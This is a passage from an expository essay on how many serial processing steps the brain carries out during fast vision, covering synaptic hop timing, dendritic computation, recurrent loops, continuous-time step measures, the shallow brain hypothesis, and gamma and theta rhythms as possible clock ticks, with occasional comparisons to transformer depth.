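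Activity in the simulation's three levels also overlapped so much that Thorpe and Gautrais doubt whether the average cell on a higher level started any later than the average cell on a lower one, which makes it hard to count stages. Start times vary in real neurons too. When experimenters rotated a pattern of stripes away from the angle that a V1 neuron prefers, the neuron started firing up to 20 or 30 milliseconds later, which is two or three times the delay between one area and the next. The 10 milliseconds per area are therefore the pace of the fastest signals, and higher areas start long before lower ones finish their work.

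### Recognising animals in photographs

All this concerns individual neurons in monkeys. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot looked for a comparable limit in people. Participants saw each photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to respond only if it contained an animal. They had never seen the photographs before, so they couldn't answer from memory.

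Thorpe, Fize and Marlot recorded electrical activity from the scalp, because reaction times also include the time it takes to move. About 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, the signal at the front of the head became more negative on trials without an animal than on trials with one. They concluded that the visual processing had taken less than 150 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds a stage, that allows at most about 15 stages, and fewer if we subtract the eye's slow initial response.

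A difference between two signals shows that the brain has distinguished two sets of pictures, but not necessarily that it has recognised an animal, because photographs of animals may also differ from others in simpler ways, such as colour or texture. Johnson and Olshausen (2003), in *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition*, found two distinct types of signal when people categorised natural images. One was tied to when the image appeared and arose at around 135 milliseconds. If a later signal reflects recognition, 150 milliseconds is too short for the whole process.

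Eye movements suggest that it isn't far off, though. *Ultra-Sparse Representations in Neural Networks* (Thorpe, 2019) reports that when people had to look towards a target, their fastest reliable eye movements took 100 milliseconds for faces, 120 for animals and 140 for vehicles. These times include setting the eyes in motion, so some visual decisions need even less time. Typical responses are slower, and the fastest ones don't show that people have taken in the whole scene by then.

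Practice does not seem to shorten the chain. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on some of the photographs for three weeks, and found that they categorised completely new scenes as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers conclude that the number of stages can't be reduced. This is some evidence that a human brain needs all the hops, since three weeks of practice gave it a good opportunity to find a shortcut. But people have practised recognising animals all their lives, so any shortcut may already be in use. A different kind of network might also manage the task with fewer steps.

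### How well the hop works as a unit

Dependence is the criterion that the synaptic hop meets best. A neuron in V2 can't respond to a picture until some neurons in V1 have done so. But the V2 neuron fires as soon as enough of its inputs have arrived, and later inputs affect only its next spike. The MLP in a transformer, by contrast, needs all its inputs before it can compute its output.

A single hop does a large but bounded amount of work. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) cites a model-based estimate that a pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the human cortex combines input from 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, about three times as many as in a rodent. A tree of two-input adders would need 15 levels to sum 30,000 numbers. The neuron does this in one hop because currents from all over the cell add up. Not all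 the synapses are active at once, but if every input neuron fired once a second, about 300 spikes would arrive in 10 milliseconds, and adding 300 numbers would still take 9 levels.

The main weakness of the synaptic hop as a unit is that its duration varies, from about 2 milliseconds to 30 or more. The same neuron can be fast or slow depending on how strong its input is and how close it already was to firing. Speed also differs between senses. Thorpe and colleagues mention that neurons in a bat's auditory cortex can respond 8 milliseconds after a sound, which leaves only a couple of milliseconds for each stage on the way. Converting seconds of thought into hops at a fixed 5 or 10 milliseconds each therefore relies on an average that may be several times too long or too short for a particular chain of neurons.

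Whether the hop can be divided into smaller serial steps depends on what a neuron does with its inputs before it fires. In the integrate-and-fire model, the neuron only adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold, so the hop contains no smaller serial steps, but real dendrites do more than this.

### A single neuron as a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They started with a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, including its branches and membrane channels. They fed random spikes into synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded its response. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, from the input spikes alone, the voltage in the cell body and whether the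 cell would fire in each millisecond.

They first tried the method on a plain integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the pyramidal cell, they tried many deep and wide fully connected networks, but none fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment of the input, did fit well. With seven layers of 128 channels each, it scored 0.991 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage.

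The journal version, published in 2021 under the same title, gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, says that imitating one cortical neuron takes about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. This fits the seven-layer network, which has 7 × 128 = 896 channels.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. The neurotransmitter glutamate opens AMPA receptors whatever the voltage, but NMDA receptors let much more current through if the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of an input at an NMDA receptor therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing, and several inputs close together on a branch can have a far larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell. NMDA currents also last for tens of milliseconds, so an input can interact with one that came well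 before it. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Beniaguev and colleagues conclude that each cortical neuron is a multi-layered processing unit. If each of the seven layers were a serial step, a chain of ten hops would contain 70 steps, and the hundred-step argument would undercount serial steps by a factor of seven.

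But a network can need more layers to imitate a computation than the original has steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, count the multiplication of two numbers as a single gate. A common type of artificial network, which can only add, multiply by fixed weights and replace negative numbers with zero, can't multiply two inputs exactly. It has to approximate the product with many flat pieces, and the most efficient way to do this accurately takes several layers. Multiplication still counts as one step, and a dendrite likewise does in one step something that the artificial network has to build up from parts of a different kind.

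Training may also have missed a network with fewer than seven layers that would do as well, and a less demanding test than predicting spikes to the millisecond might need fewer layers. The inputs were also random and scattered evenly over the dendrites, unlike the inputs a cell receives in a living brain. ELSC leaves the question of which of these computational abilities the brain actually uses to future work.

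The NMDA result is the best reason to think that some of the depth is real. Removing a physical mechanism from the cell reduced the depth of the imitation, as we would expect if the extra layers stood in for something the cell does. A pyramidal cell also contains a short chain of events that each have something like a threshold. Inputs on one branch can set off a local NMDA spike, activity from several branches can trigger a larger calcium spike near the top of the cell, and this can help the cell body fire. That makes about three steps in a row rather than seven, and many spikes probably don't involve all of them.

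Fast vision may not leave time for these inner steps in the dendrites. NMDA currents build up and fade over tens of milliseconds, while the first signals pass through an entire visual area in about ten. A neuron that fires once in that time may well do so before its dendrites have done much more than add up their inputs. The inner steps would then matter mostly in slower processing, where a hop takes longer anyway.

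All these results come from a model of a rat neuron, and human neurons are probably more complicated. Eichler and colleagues describe human dendrites as branching more than rodent dendrites and carrying many more synapses. Local spikes in human dendrites depend mainly on calcium, while those in rodent dendrites depend mainly on sodium. A human neuron might therefore need a larger network to imitate it. It may also have a longer internal chain of events, but we couldn't determine that from the network's size alone.

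## Recurrent loops within and between cortical areas

A signal travelling from a monkey's eye to the cells that respond to faces makes ten hops, one for each layer of neurons, if it only moves forwards. In the cortex, it can also turn back along feedback and lateral connections. Neuroscientists call these connections recurrent because they return a network's output to earlier stages. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) argue in *Going in circles is the way forward* that recurrence lets a brain with few areas compute for longer. For example, a signal that goes through the same three areas four times passes through twelve stages. One round of a loop could therefore also count as a serial step.

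### Unrolling a loop

Take a network of three areas, with an image x as its input. If h stands for the activity of all three areas, one round of processing turns the old activity into the new:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x)

After three rounds the activity is h₃ = f(f(f(h₀, x), x), x). We unroll the network by drawing a copy of the three areas for each round and turning every feedback connection into an arrow from one copy to the next. The result is a feedforward network that computes the same function.

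The network's depth depends on where the feedback goes. If the top area sends signals back to the bottom one, the longest path through three rounds has nine stages. If each area sends feedback only to the one just below, the longest path has seven. So even in this tiny network, a round has no fixed number of stages.

A feedforward network has the same depth for every input, while a recurrent one can run for as long as the input requires. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider this one of the main advantages of recurrence. They describe a model by Spoerer and colleagues that stops once its confidence in its answer reaches a threshold, which happened quickly for many images and took longer for hard ones. By changing the threshold, Spoerer and colleagues could match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using about the same average number of arithmetic operations as each.

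But if the unrolled network computes the same function, a deep enough feedforward network can do everything that a recurrent one can do in a limited time. It may do more, because its copies don't have to share connection strengths. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but reply that an unrolled brain might not fit into a skull. Running the whole cortex for ten rounds without loops would take ten copies of it, or 160 billion neurons instead of 16 billion. The extra connections would use energy, and either the genome would have to specify them or the animal would have to learn them.

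The longest path is the same length in a recurrent network and its unrolled equivalent, so recurrence reduces the number of neurons needed but not the number of serial steps. Looped transformers, which send a token through the same layers several times, reduce the number of parameters in the same way. As with any other chain, the number of rounds is only an upper limit on how many serial steps the computation needs. If the update were linear, the rounds could be combined, as Mamba's token updates can.

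### Images that take longer to recognise

Kar et al. (2019) looked for extra rounds of processing in monkeys. They showed two monkeys 1,320 images for 100 milliseconds each. Every image contained one of ten kinds of object. After each image, the monkey saw two objects and looked at the one that had been in the image. Kar et al. gave the same task to AlexNet, a feedforward network with eight layers. The monkeys did far better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well on 149 "control" images.

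Kar et al. also recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the visual sequence. For every 10 milliseconds, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object in the image from the spikes. They counted an image as solved once the classifier matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median solution time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

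The IT neurons started responding to both sets of images at practically the same time, so the delay did not begin in the eye or the early visual areas. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds when Kar et al. equalised contrast and other simple image properties, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys viewed the images without having to choose.

Kar et al. put the stages of the visual system 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, so they interpret 30 milliseconds as at least two additional stages. They can't say where these stages are. The signal may go back to V4 or even V1, detour through the prefrontal cortex or a structure below the cortex, or circulate within IT. The number of steps depends on the route. According to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, feedback can affect the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds. A trip from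 IT to V4 and back would then take about 20 of the 30 milliseconds. Within IT, at 5 milliseconds per hop, there would be time for six hops.

The delay might also arise without extra stages. Peters and colleagues note that if activity takes time to build up at each stage, even a purely feedforward network can respond later to some images than to others. The identical starting times in IT don't rule this out, because activity can start at the same moment but build up at different speeds.

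Another experiment by Kar et al. makes loops a more likely explanation. They replaced the image with a scrambled pattern, which is thought to disrupt feedback while leaving the first forward sweep mostly intact. When the pattern appeared early, the monkeys' accuracy fell more on challenge images than on control images. When the monkeys saw the image for 267 milliseconds first, the difference disappeared. This fits a process that needs more time for hard images, but the pattern might also interrupt a slow feedforward build-up.

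Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call AlexNet long outdated and see hardly any reason to use it as a default model of vision. An image that is hard for AlexNet may only reveal a peculiarity of that network. However, Kar et al. also tested newer networks with more than 20 layers. These failed on fewer images, and the images they still failed on took IT even longer to solve than the original challenge images.

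Some recognition takes far longer than 145 milliseconds. In the experiments in *What takes the brain so long* (2020), people took hundreds to thousands of milliseconds to recognise minimal images, which are small fragments of pictures that people can only just recognise. At 10 milliseconds per stage, one second would allow a hundred stages. But we can't tell from the duration whether the brain goes through a hundred dependent stages, tries out several guesses, or repeats much the same computation until the noise averages out.

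### Recurrent models with ten-millisecond steps

Researchers can directly control the number of iterations in an artificial network, unlike in a monkey. In *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*, Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018) added loops within layers and feedback between layers to networks that classify photographs. Each time step moves the signal up by one layer, whereas most recurrent models of vision treat a complete pass from input to output as one step. They set the step to 10 milliseconds to match the delay between cortical areas. With this timing, feedback can reach a low layer while the first signals are still on their way to the top.

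Adding loops also adds parameters, which could improve a network even if the repetition did nothing. To control for this, Nayebi and colleagues trained a copy of each network that had the same parameters but ran for only as many steps as it took to use every connection once. With standard types of recurrent circuit, the full version's extra steps made little difference. With a new type, which could regulate how much input it let through and initially passed signals on unchanged, a six-layer network did substantially better than its short-running copy.

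Nayebi and colleagues then searched through thousands of designs. A typical network from the search classified 72.9% of test images correctly with 15.5 million parameters. ResNet-34, a feedforward network with nearly twice as many layers, reached 73.1% with 21.8 million. This is good evidence that iterations can replace layers, but more iterations are not always better. One design from the early, random part of the search was hardly better than a network without loops when it ran for the full time. A copy that ran for a shorter time did better than the network without loops.

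Whether the brain uses its loops in this way is harder to establish. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) compared when a recurrent network called CORnet-S solved each image with when monkey IT did. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, although nobody had trained the network to match the monkeys' timing. Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that their best recurrent models matched the solution times in IT better than even a feedforward network with 152 layers.

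Nayebi and colleagues' results for the neurons' activity were less clear. Kar et al. had found that AlexNet predicted IT responses much worse after 150 milliseconds than at the start, and that deeper networks predicted the late responses somewhat better, perhaps because their additional layers did the work of the brain's extra rounds. Nayebi and colleagues compared more networks and found that the fit to late responses did not steadily improve with depth. A simple feedforward network also predicted a monkey's responses about as well as another monkey's neurons did. Some of the activity that the models fail to predict may therefore be peculiar to one animal and unrelated to recognition.

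Some evidence also suggests that recurrence has no special advantage over depth. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested fifteen networks and 218 people on images of objects that were partly covered, cut up, scrambled or placed in front of clutter. Earlier research had linked all these manipulations to recurrent processing. The networks' performance depended mostly on their size, and loops helped no more than extra layers did. This is roughly what we would expect from unrolling. The experiments with artificial networks support the idea that hard images need more depth, but they don't show whether a brain gets that depth from loops.

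### Feedback that doesn't wait for a full round

Programmers built time steps into the models of Nayebi and colleagues, but real neurons change continuously. We can simulate the same 100 milliseconds of neural activity in 100 steps of one millisecond or in 1,000 steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so the number of steps is a property of the simulation rather than the brain.

People who count rounds of a loop usually reason as follows. Neuron A fires and helps neuron B to fire, which in turn helps A to fire again. If both fire 20 times a second, each waits about 50 milliseconds between spikes, so one round takes about 100 milliseconds. A few rounds take several hundred, and feedback can't contribute to anything as fast as recognising a face. In earlier experiments, neurons in a monkey's temporal cortex had conveyed 59% of their information about which face it saw within 20 milliseconds. Treves,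 Rolls and Simmen (1997), in *Time for retrieval in recurrent associative memories*, argue that this leaves enough time for feedback to matter, and that the reasoning about rounds goes wrong in three places:

- A connection has an effect before any loop closes. A single spike from A can bring forward the next spike of B if B was already close to its threshold, whether or not B ever sends anything back.
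- No single pair of cells matters much. Each neuron responds to thousands of inputs, so the activity of the whole population can shift before most cells have fired even once in response to the image.
- The neurons aren't synchronised, so no moment exists at which one round ends and the next begins.

A new input slightly advances or delays the spikes of cells that spontaneous activity has already brought close to threshold. Those spikes shift the timing of other cells' spikes, and the pattern starts to change almost immediately. Treves and colleagues compare this to an elastic wave, which travels at a different speed from the particles that carry it.

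A simple equation shows how the rounds overlap. Let r be the firing rate of a population that receives an input I and excites itself with strength w, which is less than 1:

τ · dr/dt = −r + I + w·r

The time constant τ describes how slowly the population responds. In the end r settles at I/(1 − w), which equals I·(1 + w + w² + …). The first term comes from input that has gone straight through, the second from signals that have gone round the loop once, the third from signals that have gone round twice, and so on. If the population worked in rounds, the terms would arrive one after another. By solving the equation, we can work out how much of each has arrived at a given time:

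| Time since the input began | Straight through | Once round | Twice round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 τ | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 τ | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| 3 τ | 95% | 80% | 58% |

After one time constant, a quarter of the signal that travels once around the loop has already arrived, although the direct signal is far from complete. All the rounds run at the same time, each slightly behind the previous one.

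Treves and colleagues analysed a much more realistic network of spiking neurons. Near its final state, its activity settles as a sum of many components, each fading at its own rate. The fastest take about a millisecond. An important group depends on the currents at excitatory synapses, which can fade in as little as 5 to 10 milliseconds. Others, which involve slow inhibition or the tiring of neurons, last much longer. A substantial part of the settling can therefore happen in little more than 5 to 10 milliseconds, about as long as the signal spends in one visual area. Many researchers took the 10 milliseconds per area as proof of purely feedforward processing, but that time may already include some feedback.

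The simulations were less impressive. Treves and colleagues stored 40 patterns in an attractor network, whose connections pull its activity towards the nearest stored pattern. The network had 8,192 excitatory and 500 inhibitory cells. Given a fifth of one pattern as a cue, it recovered only part of the pattern, in about 50 to 100 milliseconds. With stronger connections it recovered more, but its activity was unstable and either spread to every cell or fell back. Treves and colleagues attribute this to the kind of inhibition in the model. Their analysis applies to connections within one population. They expect loops between distant areas, which add travel time, to matter only after 50 milliseconds or more.

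### Counting steps in continuous time

Dividing the duration of a computation by a time constant gives at most the number of times the activity could have changed substantially. For a glance of 200 milliseconds and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, that number is 20. The number of serial steps may be smaller, because a population that has settled computes nothing new as more time constants pass. The result also depends on which time constant we use. The network analysed by Treves and colleagues has many, from about one millisecond upwards, and feedback changes them. In the simple equation above, the population as a whole settles with a time constant of τ/(1 − w), which is twice τ if w is 0.5 and ten times τ if w is 0.9.

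Computer scientists have a different measure for systems that change continuously. Suppose the variables of the system are a point y that moves through space according to dy/dt = p(y), where p consists of polynomials. Time is a poor measure of how much such a system computes, because we can multiply p by 1,000 and get the same result a thousand times sooner. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly instead measure the length of the path that the point travels:

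length = ∫ ‖dy/dt‖ dt

For example, a variable that starts at 1 and decays towards 0 travels a distance of 1, however fast it decays. A system could include an extra variable z that grows exponentially and speeds up all the others. After 20 units of time, the others would have gone through about 485 million units' worth of change, but the growth of z would also have added about 485 million to the length.

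In 2017 Bournez, Graça and Pouly proved that these systems can solve a yes-or-no problem with a path whose length is polynomial in the size of the input exactly when an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time. Path length is therefore the continuous-time counterpart of the number of steps a computer takes, and measuring it doesn't require dividing the path into steps.

Path length would be difficult to use for a brain. The theorem treats all polynomials alike, so we can't use it to determine whether a path of length 100 corresponds to 100 steps or 10,000. The length also depends on the units, and is a thousand times greater if we measure firing rates per second instead of per millisecond. If a million neurons all make the same change at once, the path is a thousand times longer than for one neuron, because its length grows with the square root of the number of neurons, but the chain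 of dependence is no deeper. Random fluctuations also add length without adding computation. Path length shows that a continuous system can have something like a number of steps, but we can't use it to calculate that number for the cortex.

If a local recurrent circuit in the cortex needs at least 5 to 10 milliseconds to change its activity substantially, it can do so at most 20 to 40 times in a 200-millisecond glance. This limit is rough, and it does not show how many of those changes depend on each other or how many are necessary.

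### The shallow brain hypothesis

So far, all the routes have led through the cortex. In *How deep is the brain?* (2023), Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru point out that every cortical area, high or low in the hierarchy, also exchanges signals directly with structures below the cortex. They propose that the brain combines the deep sequence of areas with a massively parallel, shallow architecture, which they call the shallow brain hypothesis. As the University of Amsterdam's *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023) explains, the shallow computations can provide shortcuts to decisions that would otherwise take too long. (The loop through the basal ganglia is one route that joins the cortex to these deeper structures.)

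For example, a flash of light sets off a short chain of signals and a long one, either of which can move the eyes. In the short chain, some cells in the retina send signals straight to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that passes them to the nerve cells controlling the eye muscles. In the long chain, signals go from the retina through the thalamus to V1, then to areas in the parietal and frontal cortex, and then to the colliculus.

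Lee, Baracco and colleagues simulated the two routes together in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* (2026). Their model received a cue and then two squares as input, and had to look either towards the brighter square or away from it, depending on the cue. The shallow route had a single hidden layer and could only find the brighter square. The deep route could also use the cue, and it switched off the shallow route when the task was to look away. The model's average reaction times were 189 milliseconds for looking towards the brighter square and 241 for looking away, close to the 179 and 231 measured in an experiment. In a second version of the model, the shallow route produced the response on most of the easy trials, where the squares differed greatly in brightness, and the deep route did so on most of the hard ones.

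Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment or simulation had previously confirmed the shallow brain hypothesis. Their model shows that two routes of different depth can share a task and produce plausible reaction times. It is weaker evidence that the brain divides the work this way, because they built both the shallow route and the signal that switches it off into the model by hand.

The model also illustrates why a delay is a poor measure of the number of stages. Its neurons have a time constant of 100 milliseconds, and the deep route has several more layers than the shallow one, yet the deep route took only 52 milliseconds longer. This is presumably because each layer starts responding while the one before is still changing. If each layer had to settle before the next could start, the difference would be several hundred milliseconds.

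If the shallow brain hypothesis is right, the brain processes a single input along several paths of different serial depths at once. The longest path sets the maximum possible depth, but a much shorter one may produce the response, and which path does so can change from one trial to the next. A standard transformer, by contrast, runs through all its layers before it produces a token, whether the token is easy or hard to predict.

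## Gamma and theta cycles as candidate clock ticks

Voltages in a computer chip change continuously, as they do in the brain, but engineers can count the chip's steps exactly because it has a clock. On each tick, every part of the chip takes in the results of the previous tick. How the voltages change between ticks doesn't matter, as long as they settle before the next tick. If a brain rhythm worked this way, one cycle would be an obvious serial step.

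Maass (2001), in *On the relevance of time in neural computation and learning*, sets out what a nervous system would have to be like for the usual step-by-step network models to fit it. One of two assumptions has to hold:

- Assumption A: a clock divides the activity of the whole system into steps. In each step a neuron either fires or doesn't, and this depends only on which neurons fired in the step before. The exact moment within the step doesn't matter.
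- Assumption B: the exact times of spikes carry no information. All that matters is how many spikes a neuron produces in a window of a certain length.

Fast vision is hard to reconcile with Assumption B, because one or two spikes per neuron are too few to convey a rate. Maass also describes a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly that fits Assumption B only some of the time. When a pattern of bars moves past at a constant speed, the neuron's firing rate reflects the speed and its exact spike times carry no information, but when the speed keeps changing, the timing of each spike carries several bits on average. Even when Assumption B holds, it wouldn't by itself give us steps to count, because firing rates can change continuously.

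Maass thinks Assumption A may hold in some nervous systems. In locusts, for example, smells set off an oscillation that might serve as a clock. But he says that many important biological systems satisfy neither assumption. In mammals, the main candidates for a clock are the gamma and theta rhythms.

### One round of competition per gamma cycle

Gamma rhythms come from interactions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*, a review, describes the most familiar mechanism. A group of excitatory cells fires and triggers nearby inhibitory cells, which a moment later silence all the cells around them. As the inhibition wears off, the excitatory cells fire again and start the next cycle. In another mechanism, inhibitory cells produce the rhythm by inhibiting each other, as long as they receive enough excitation to keep firing. In both mechanisms,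 the length of a cycle depends on the strength of the input and the delays at the synapses.

This mechanism could turn each cycle into a round of competition. Suppose that without inhibition, a cell's input would hold its voltage a millivolts above the threshold. A wave of inhibition then pushes the voltage down by G millivolts and fades with time constant τ. The cell reaches its threshold when the remaining inhibition equals a, which happens at

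t = τ · ln(G / a)

If G = 20 and τ = 10 milliseconds, a cell with drive a = 5 fires after 13.9 milliseconds, one with a = 4 after 16.1, and one with a = 2 would fire after 23. If the inhibitory cells take 3 milliseconds to respond to the first spike, the next wave of inhibition arrives after 16.9 milliseconds, when the first two cells have fired, and prevents the third from firing. A cell fires only if its drive is at least 74% of the highest in the group, whatever the absolute values. The cycle therefore selects the most strongly driven cells. Each cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds, so it repeats about 60 times a second, well within the gamma range.

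Recordings fit part of this picture. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* notes that excitatory cells tend to fire in the phase of the gamma cycle when inhibition is weakest. But even a perfectly regular gamma rhythm would be too slow to be a global clock for fast vision. The first signals take about 40 milliseconds to get from V1 to the front of the inferotemporal cortex, four areas further on. If each area had to wait for the next tick of a 60-hertz clock, they would take 67 milliseconds.

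### Clock or filtered noise

*Is Gamma-Band Activity in the Local Field Potential of V1 Cortex a "Clock" or Filtered Noise?* (Burns, Xing and Shapley, 2011) requires a gamma clock to keep a stable frequency and phase over time. Otherwise, communication between areas can fail. If a receiving area cycles 50 times a second and a sending area 60 times, they are half a cycle apart after 50 milliseconds, and spikes timed for the receiver's most receptive phase arrive in its least receptive one.

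A recording can show gamma oscillations even if gamma doesn't act as a clock. If we take random noise and remove all frequencies outside the gamma range, the remaining signal oscillates about as fast as gamma, growing for a few cycles and then fading. Burns, Xing and Shapley traced the frequency and phase of gamma bursts recorded in monkey V1 during visual stimulation. They compared these bursts with simulated clock signals hidden in noise and with filtered noise that contained no clock. They couldn't statistically distinguish the monkeys' gamma bursts from the filtered noise.

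*Stochastic generation of gamma-band activity in primary visual cortex* (Xing, Shen and colleagues, 2012) compared awake and anaesthetised monkeys, because anaesthesia might disrupt a clock. Anaesthesia lowered the average frequency, but the activity was equally irregular in both states. The peak frequency varied widely, and oscillations started and stopped at random, lasting less than 100 milliseconds on average. At 50 cycles a second, a burst of average length would provide at most five ticks. *Membrane Potential Dynamics of Spontaneous and Visually Evoked Gamma Activity in V1* (Perrenoud, Pennartz and Gentet, 2016) found even shorter bursts in awake mice, with strong gamma activity lasting one to three cycles.

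"Filtered noise" can make gamma sound like an artefact of the analysis, but a physical circuit can also do the filtering. Spyropoulos, Saponati and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous variability in gamma dynamics described by a damped harmonic oscillator*, showed that a very simple equation reproduces the gamma rhythm in V1 of awake macaques:

d²x/dt² + 2γ · dx/dt + ω² · x = noise

Here x is the recorded voltage, ω sets the natural frequency, and γ determines how quickly an undisturbed oscillation dies away. A playground swing that people push at random moments moves in a similar way, roughly keeping its own pace while the pushes change the size and timing of its swings. The equation also describes a simple circuit of excitatory and inhibitory cells with random input, so the rhythm may well come from the mechanism described above even if it is irregular.

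In both the model and the recordings, the size of one cycle predicts the size of the next well, but the duration of one cycle predicts little about the duration of the next. A clock needs the opposite, because its intervals must be even even if its ticks vary in strength. *The stabilized supralinear network accounts for the contrast dependence*, a 2024 modelling study, likewise concludes that the evidence best fits random fluctuations as the source of gamma in the visual cortex.

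Spyropoulos and colleagues also showed that researchers can easily miscount gamma cycles. Earlier work in the rat hippocampus had found that larger cycles last longer, with a correlation of 0.61. Spyropoulos and colleagues applied the same method to monkey recordings from before the stimulus appeared, when the spectrum had no gamma peak. The method still detected many "cycles" and gave a correlation of 0.605. It also gave a positive correlation in artificial noise. They therefore developed a stricter method that accepts only stretches of signal whose phase advances steadily. Anyone who wanted to measure thinking speed in gamma cycles would first have to show that the recording contains them.

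Gamma is also not a global rhythm. It loses its coherence over longer distances, because signals take time to travel and connections are uneven (Fernandez-Ruiz, Sirota and colleagues, 2023, *Over and above frequency*). A single place can have several gamma rhythms, so we would have to decide which one was the clock. CA1, a part of the hippocampus, receives one at 30 to 50 cycles a second from the neighbouring area CA3 and one at 60 to 100 from the entorhinal cortex, and generates another at 100 to 150 itself. Large striped patterns produce two gamma rhythms in monkey V1, at about 20 to 35 and 40 to 65 cycles a second, according to *Differential burst dynamics of slow and fast gamma rhythms* (2026).

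Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that a gamma rhythm is a sign of which circuit is active and which inputs are driving it, and that it doesn't carry out any particular cognitive function. They propose classifying gamma rhythms by these circuits instead of by frequency. They also compare gamma bursts to spikes, as units of activity for a group of neurons. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) objects that their own evidence undermines the comparison. Unlike a spike, which is all-or-none and belongs to one cell, gamma varies continuously in strength, changes its frequency with the input, and involves a different selection of neurons in each cycle. The objection seems right if a unit must have clear boundaries, which we need for counting.

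A gamma cycle could be a step even if its timing is irregular. Some computer processors have no clock. Each part starts when the previous one signals that it has finished, so the computation still consists of steps, but their lengths vary. Similarly, a gamma cycle could be a round of competition that takes 12 milliseconds on one occasion and 30 on another. But then we couldn't convert seconds of thought into a number of cycles, particularly because the brain keeps working between gamma bursts.

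### Several items in one theta cycle

Theta is a better timekeeper, at least in rodents. While a rat runs, the theta rhythm in its hippocampus lasts for seconds at a time, and most hippocampal neurons receive rhythmic input from it, as Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues note. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location.

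Place cells also fire in a particular order within each theta cycle. Cells for the rat's current position fire early in the cycle, followed by cells for places further and further ahead, so the activity sweeps along the path in front of the rat in about a tenth of a second. The next cycle starts again from the rat's current position.

In 1995 John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that people remember lists using a similar arrangement, called the theta-gamma code, in which gamma cycles are nested inside theta cycles. If someone is trying to remember the digits 7, 3, 9, 1, the neurons that stand for 7 would fire in the first gamma cycle, those for 3 in the second, and so on. After a pause, the next theta cycle would start again with 7. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* puts each item's window at 10 to 30 milliseconds and the capacity at four to eight items per theta cycle, close to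 the seven or so items people can typically keep in mind. For example, with 6 theta cycles and 40 gamma cycles a second, each theta cycle has room for between six and seven items. Each window also lasts roughly as long as people seem to take per item when they search a memorised list.

Bahramisharif, Jensen and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Serial representation of items during working memory maintenance at letter-selective cortical sites*, using electrodes in the brains of neurosurgical patients who were remembering letters. They looked for sites where the strength of gamma activity depended on which letter the patient saw. According to the summary in *Behavioral fluctuation reflecting theta-rhythmic activation of sequential working memory*, while the patients held several letters in memory, activity at these sites was tied to the theta rhythm and followed the order in which the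 letters had appeared. This is the best evidence for the code in people, although each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

The gamma part of the code has less support. In many versions of the model, each item has a fixed slot in the theta cycle, so gamma cycles should begin at the same theta phases in every cycle. *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* found that these phases vary from one theta cycle to the next. A looser code could still work if only the order of the items mattered, not their exact phase.

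But the order is also in doubt. *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* (Liebe, Niediek and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 1,420 neurons in and around the hippocampus of 16 people with epilepsy. The patients saw four pictures in a row, one every 400 milliseconds, remembered them for about two and a half seconds, and then tried to pick the correct sequence from four options. They were right 77% of the time. Some neurons responded strongly to one of the pictures, and Liebe and colleagues checked when these neurons fired during the wait.

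The results matched one prediction of the code, that a neuron's preferred phase in the theta cycle would depend on whether its picture had come first, second, third or fourth. This was true only on trials the patient got right, which suggests that the phase is related to memory. The phases for neighbouring positions were about 21 milliseconds apart, the length of a typical gamma cycle.

However, the phases did not follow the order of the positions more often than expected by chance. Four positions can be arranged around a cycle in six orders, because the starting point is arbitrary, so about 17% of the neurons should show the order 1-2-3-4 by chance. About 15% did, and 18% showed the reverse order.

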